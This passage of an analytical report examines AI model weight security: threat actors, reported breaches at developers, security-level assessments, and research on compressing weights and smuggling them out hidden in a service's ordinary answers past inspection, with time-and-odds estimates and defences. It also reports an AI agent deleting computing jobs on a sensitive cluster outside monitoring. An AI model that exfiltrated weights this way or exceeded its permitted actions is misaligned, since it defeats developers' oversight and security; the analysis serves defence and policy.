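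Many of these restrictions exist because people carry ideas in their heads. A company can protect its weights with less disruption to daily work, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that it might reasonably choose level four for its weights and only level two for its methods. The burden of ISL4 and ISL5 is therefore a poor guide to the burden of preventing weight theft alone.

The other worry is that if only a few companies can afford the highest security, and only with help from intelligence agencies, those companies and their governments will control the strongest models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes an example of such control, though it did not involve weight security. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models.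 Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it temporarily disabled both models for all customers worldwide. A government could not have cut off access in this way to models that people had already downloaded.

Tight security can also make a company less accountable. Staff who know their employer monitors them and reviews their publications may be slower to report misconduct. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection from ISL2 upwards, but a company could adopt the monitoring without that protection.

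Theft is still a bad remedy for concentrated power. The stolen copy goes to whichever state or gang has the best hackers, and the thief has no obligation to share it. A government that wants wider access can test what models can do, then support publishing the suitable ones or set rules for who may use the others.

### Rival states and criminal groups

| Argument | Rival state | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
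| Free models are nearly as good | Weak if the state wants an unreleased model | Strong for most crimes, but weak if only the stolen model can do the job |
| Distillation is a substitute | Strong for general abilities, weak for blocked or unreleased ones | Fails, because few criminals can train a large model |
| Know-how matters more | Strong if the state has enough chips and researchers | Fails, unless the group sells what it steals |
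| Thieves lack computing power | Strong against large-scale use, weak against a few attacks | Weak, because a group can rent enough for one copy |
| Strict security costs too much | Does not show that theft is harmless; costs are highest here | Does not show that theft is harmless; SL3 costs less |

Most criminals would do better to download a free model than to risk prison by stealing one that is a few months ahead. That could change if a commercial model gained a lucrative ability that no free model had, which might happen after a jump in performance like the one on AISI's hardest test.

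A state has more alternatives to theft, such as distilling the models on sale and recruiting people who know the methods, but it can pursue these and still try to steal weights. The alternatives make a released model less worth stealing. However, a state cannot distil a model that has not been released, and if it obtained the methods it would still have to train its own model. A developer's weights are therefore likely to attract the most capable thieves in the months before release, when the model's safeguards may also be unfinished.

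## How well leading developers are protected and how hard theft would be

Developers mostly keep their defences against model theft secret. The available evidence suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic can stop most criminals but not a determined state. Outsiders cannot tell whether a state has already stolen a frontier model.

### Why the clean record is weak evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. The weights of a Meta model and a Mistral model had leaked earlier, but apparently because people with legitimate access passed them on, not because of a break-in.

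Two security failures at leading developers in 2026 also fall short of a confirmed theft. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one, in which a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The contractors could send the model requests but did not take its weights. Anthropic stopped them within 90 minutes of learning about the problem, but it learned from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks.

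The other case was at OpenAI. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that participants in a bug-hunting programme, which invites people to find and report security flaws, used Anthropic's Claude to break into ChatGPT in September 2026. The breach shows that AI models can help attackers find a way in, but it is not evidence that anyone copied the weights, because access to ChatGPT does not necessarily give access to the weights behind it.

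A skilled thief would try to leave no trace, so the absence of publicly known thefts is only limited evidence that none has occurred. If each theft had a 10% chance of becoming public, three thefts would all stay secret 73% of the time. Someone who initially thought three thefts and no thefts were equally likely should therefore still put the chance of three thefts at 42% after learning that none had become public.

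The 10% is only an assumption, and it would be too low for criminals who wanted to sell or publish what they stole. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that no criminal group has stolen and spread a frontier model, but poor evidence about whether an intelligence service has stolen one. The distillation campaigns that American agencies attribute to Chinese companies are some evidence that those companies don't have the weights, since a company that had a model's weights would have less need to buy its answers in bulk. However, an intelligence service could hold a copy without sharing it with them.

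Developers may also keep breaches from the public. In early 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board, but the public learned of the breach only in 2024, from the New York Times. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), the intruder is not believed to have reached training data or algorithms. The EU Code now requires signatories to report serious breaches, but they report to the AI Office, not the public, and they can't report breaches they haven't noticed.

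A developer's monitoring can miss damaging activity on its own systems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog rud.is, summarises a case in which an AI agent deleted a large number of computing jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's automated monitoring did not cover the agent, and the company found out only because the jobs had disappeared, which was a more obvious sign than copying a file would have left.

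### What the security reviews found

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, the RAND security level meant to stop criminals and insiders but not states (summarized in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

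Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, since an outside reviewer may rate a company too low because they cannot see all of its defences, or too high because they miss badly configured systems. Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's report.

The objection matters less for the question of states, because Anthropic has said much the same about itself. Its August 2026 risk report covers ASL-3, its own security standard, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the standard's security controls are meant to prevent the theft of weights. According to rud.is's summary of the risk report, they are designed to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders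 or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws in one attack. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers, though it can judge its own defences better than those of its competitors.

Whether the companies fully reach SL3 matters more for the EU Code, which sets a similar minimum. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reads the Financial Times report as placing both companies below SL3, rather than possibly at it. Even if Mehta is right, falling below SL3 would not prove a breach of the Code, which allows alternative measures. Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders may be harder to reconcile with the Code, because every Security Goal has to cover insiders, including infiltrators, though much depends on whom Anthropic counts as sophisticated.

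The risk report lists ten controls on access to the weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access, a block on unapproved programs, physical security keys, and a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts. Several of these resemble RAND's measures for SL3. But Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell how well the controls work.

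Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, for three reasons. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security is uneven, attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences, and stealing the weights becomes more attractive as developers make it harder to copy a model through its answers (distillation).

### Spies, staff and the cost of improving

Some attempts to infiltrate AI companies rely on people instead of software. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. These applicants may only want a salary, but RAND expects states to plant spies among job candidates, among other methods. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) also mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room.

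The companies have responded by hiring people with intelligence and security experience and by restricting access to their offices. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, put a former FBI official in charge of corporate security, and divided its offices with turnstiles and closed-off spaces. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence community to watch for threats among its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. Constantin draws most of this from the Financial Times, which relied on a person familiar with each company's plans. These steps suggest that the companies take espionage seriously, but they are weaker evidence that the weights are safe, because physical barriers do not stop someone who already controls a server.

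Anthropic also postponed a training run in November 2026, partly to improve security. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* names security among the areas where the company needs to "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness. Both suggest that Anthropic sees significant problems with its security, since it would otherwise have no obvious reason to write this or to let competitors gain time.

### Moving a very large file out unnoticed

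A thief who has broken into a server still has to get the weights out. At one megabyte per second, sending the 2 terabytes of a trillion-weight model would take about 23 days, but a file 16 times smaller would take about 35 hours.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a reduction is possible. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but their compressed models have to work well and respond quickly. A thief can compress a model much further, because they can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with more training.

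The researchers compressed two small open-weight models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, and then retrained them briefly. They measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller than at 16 bits | Score after repair | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5% | 56.5% |
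| 1.5 billion weights | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9% | 56.5% |
| 1.5 billion weights | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4% | 56.5% |
| 7 billion weights | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| 7 billion weights | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2% | 70.5% |
| 7 billion weights | 1.52 | 11 | 48.5% | 70.5% |

In the main result, the smaller model lost only 1.6 percentage points of accuracy when compressed to 1.15 bits per weight. A leading existing method reduced its accuracy to chance at that size. Repairing the compressed model took a billion tokens of text, about 0.01% of the amount used to train the original model, so this step would not deter a well-funded thief.

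Brown and colleagues call this a 16-fold reduction, but going from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 is a reduction of about 14-fold. That would shrink the trillion-weight model to 144 gigabytes, which would take about 40 hours to send. The comparison also assumes that the server stores each weight in 16 bits, and many developers already use fewer. At 4 bits per weight, the original file would be 500 gigabytes and take less than six days to send. Compression would still produce a 144-gigabyte file, but that would be only about 3.5 times smaller than the original.

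The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.52 bits per weight. Its repair used only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as the smaller model's, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers suggest that bigger models may be easier to compress, because the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model stayed close to their original values even at a tenth of a bit each. But they did not test that model's capabilities after compression, so the paper's claim of up to 100-fold compression with little loss is a projection. A multiple-choice test also can't show how well a compressed frontier model would carry out a long cyberattack.

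### How compression changes the odds

Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft would take if the thief had to hide the data in the model's ordinary answers. In their scenario, the thief already controls the server and can read the weights, but the developer inspects everything that leaves. The thief therefore opens many customer accounts and collects hidden data through them. The time needed, in days, is

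T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits and c is the fraction of that size left after compression. E is the number of bits the service sends to each user per day, N is the number of accounts the thief uses, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the developer has a constant chance p of noticing on any given day, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

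The table uses the paper's estimates for a model with 1.8 trillion weights. Under these estimates, the thief has 200,000 accounts and hides data in a tenth of the output, and the developer has a 0.1% chance each day of noticing.

| What the service sends | Time and chance of success, uncompressed | Time and chance of success, 32 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days, 0.2% | 188 days, 83% |
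| Text and images | 118 days, 89% | 3.7 days, over 99% |
| Text, images and voice | 6 days, 99% | 4.4 hours, over 99% |

Compression and what the service sends both greatly affect how fast the weights could be stolen. Adding one image per user per day to the service's output makes the theft 51 times faster, a larger speedup than the 32-fold compression gives.

These odds depend heavily on assumptions that favour the thief. The paper treats 200,000 accounts as an upper limit. With 2,000, stealing the compressed weights through text and images would take about a year instead of 3.7 days. The odds also depend on the daily chance of detection. At 1%, stealing the compressed weights through text alone would succeed only 15% of the time. The model also leaves out the risk that heavier activity could make the thief easier to spot, and that compressing the weights on the developer's own machines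 could raise an alarm. However, a thief who found a way around the inspection would not need to hide the data in answers at all.

### Defences under study

Anthropic already limits outgoing data, but such a limit cannot be lower than what paying customers need. By the paper's estimates, 100 million users would receive about 3 terabytes of text a day, and the uncompressed model is not much larger, at 3.6 terabytes. A single limit for the whole service would therefore give little protection by itself.

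Limiting how much data each server can send works better. If a thousand servers shared that traffic equally, each would send 3 gigabytes a day. A thief who controlled one server and used its entire output would need 1,200 days to extract the full model, or about 38 days if the model were 32 times smaller. Brown and colleagues also suggest keeping the language model physically separate from the systems that produce images and sound, so that its server sends out little more than text. Other researchers are working on ways to verify a model's answers, which would make it harder to hide data in them, but none of these measures stops an employee who can copy the weights onto a drive.

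Another approach is to make the weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues trained a small model further to remove some of the patterns that compression exploits. This made the model only 3–10% harder to compress. If the file grew by the same proportion, a 35-hour transfer would take at most 3.5 hours longer.

A developer could also keep changing the weights in the server's memory. Some changes to the weights cancel each other out, so the model gives the same answers even though the stored numbers differ. If the server makes a new change every few minutes, pieces stolen at different times no longer fit together. The researchers found a way to undo the changes to a single layer with little computing power. Recovering all the layers at once was much harder, but they still concluded that the defence was not enough on its own. It also does little against a thief who can copy all the weights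 between two changes.

Brown and colleagues favour a defence that hides a mark in one layer of a model, recording when and where that copy was in use. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it perfectly after some further training. They did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. The mark would not prevent a theft, and a developer would need to get hold of the stolen copy to read it. That might be possible if a criminal published the copy but is unlikely if a state kept it on a closed network.

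Confidential computing could stop a theft earlier, because a thief who controlled the server's software still could not read the weights inside the chip. Some Nvidia chips already check that their basic software is genuine before they start, but not every server uses this feature. A state might still find a flaw in the chip, tamper with the chip before delivery or attack it physically.

Developers may have to decide on such protection before they build. In TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the report, warns that dozens of sites might be impossible to upgrade to the necessary level of security. He believes that the most advanced sites then under construction, including those of OpenAI's Stargate project, are also vulnerable.
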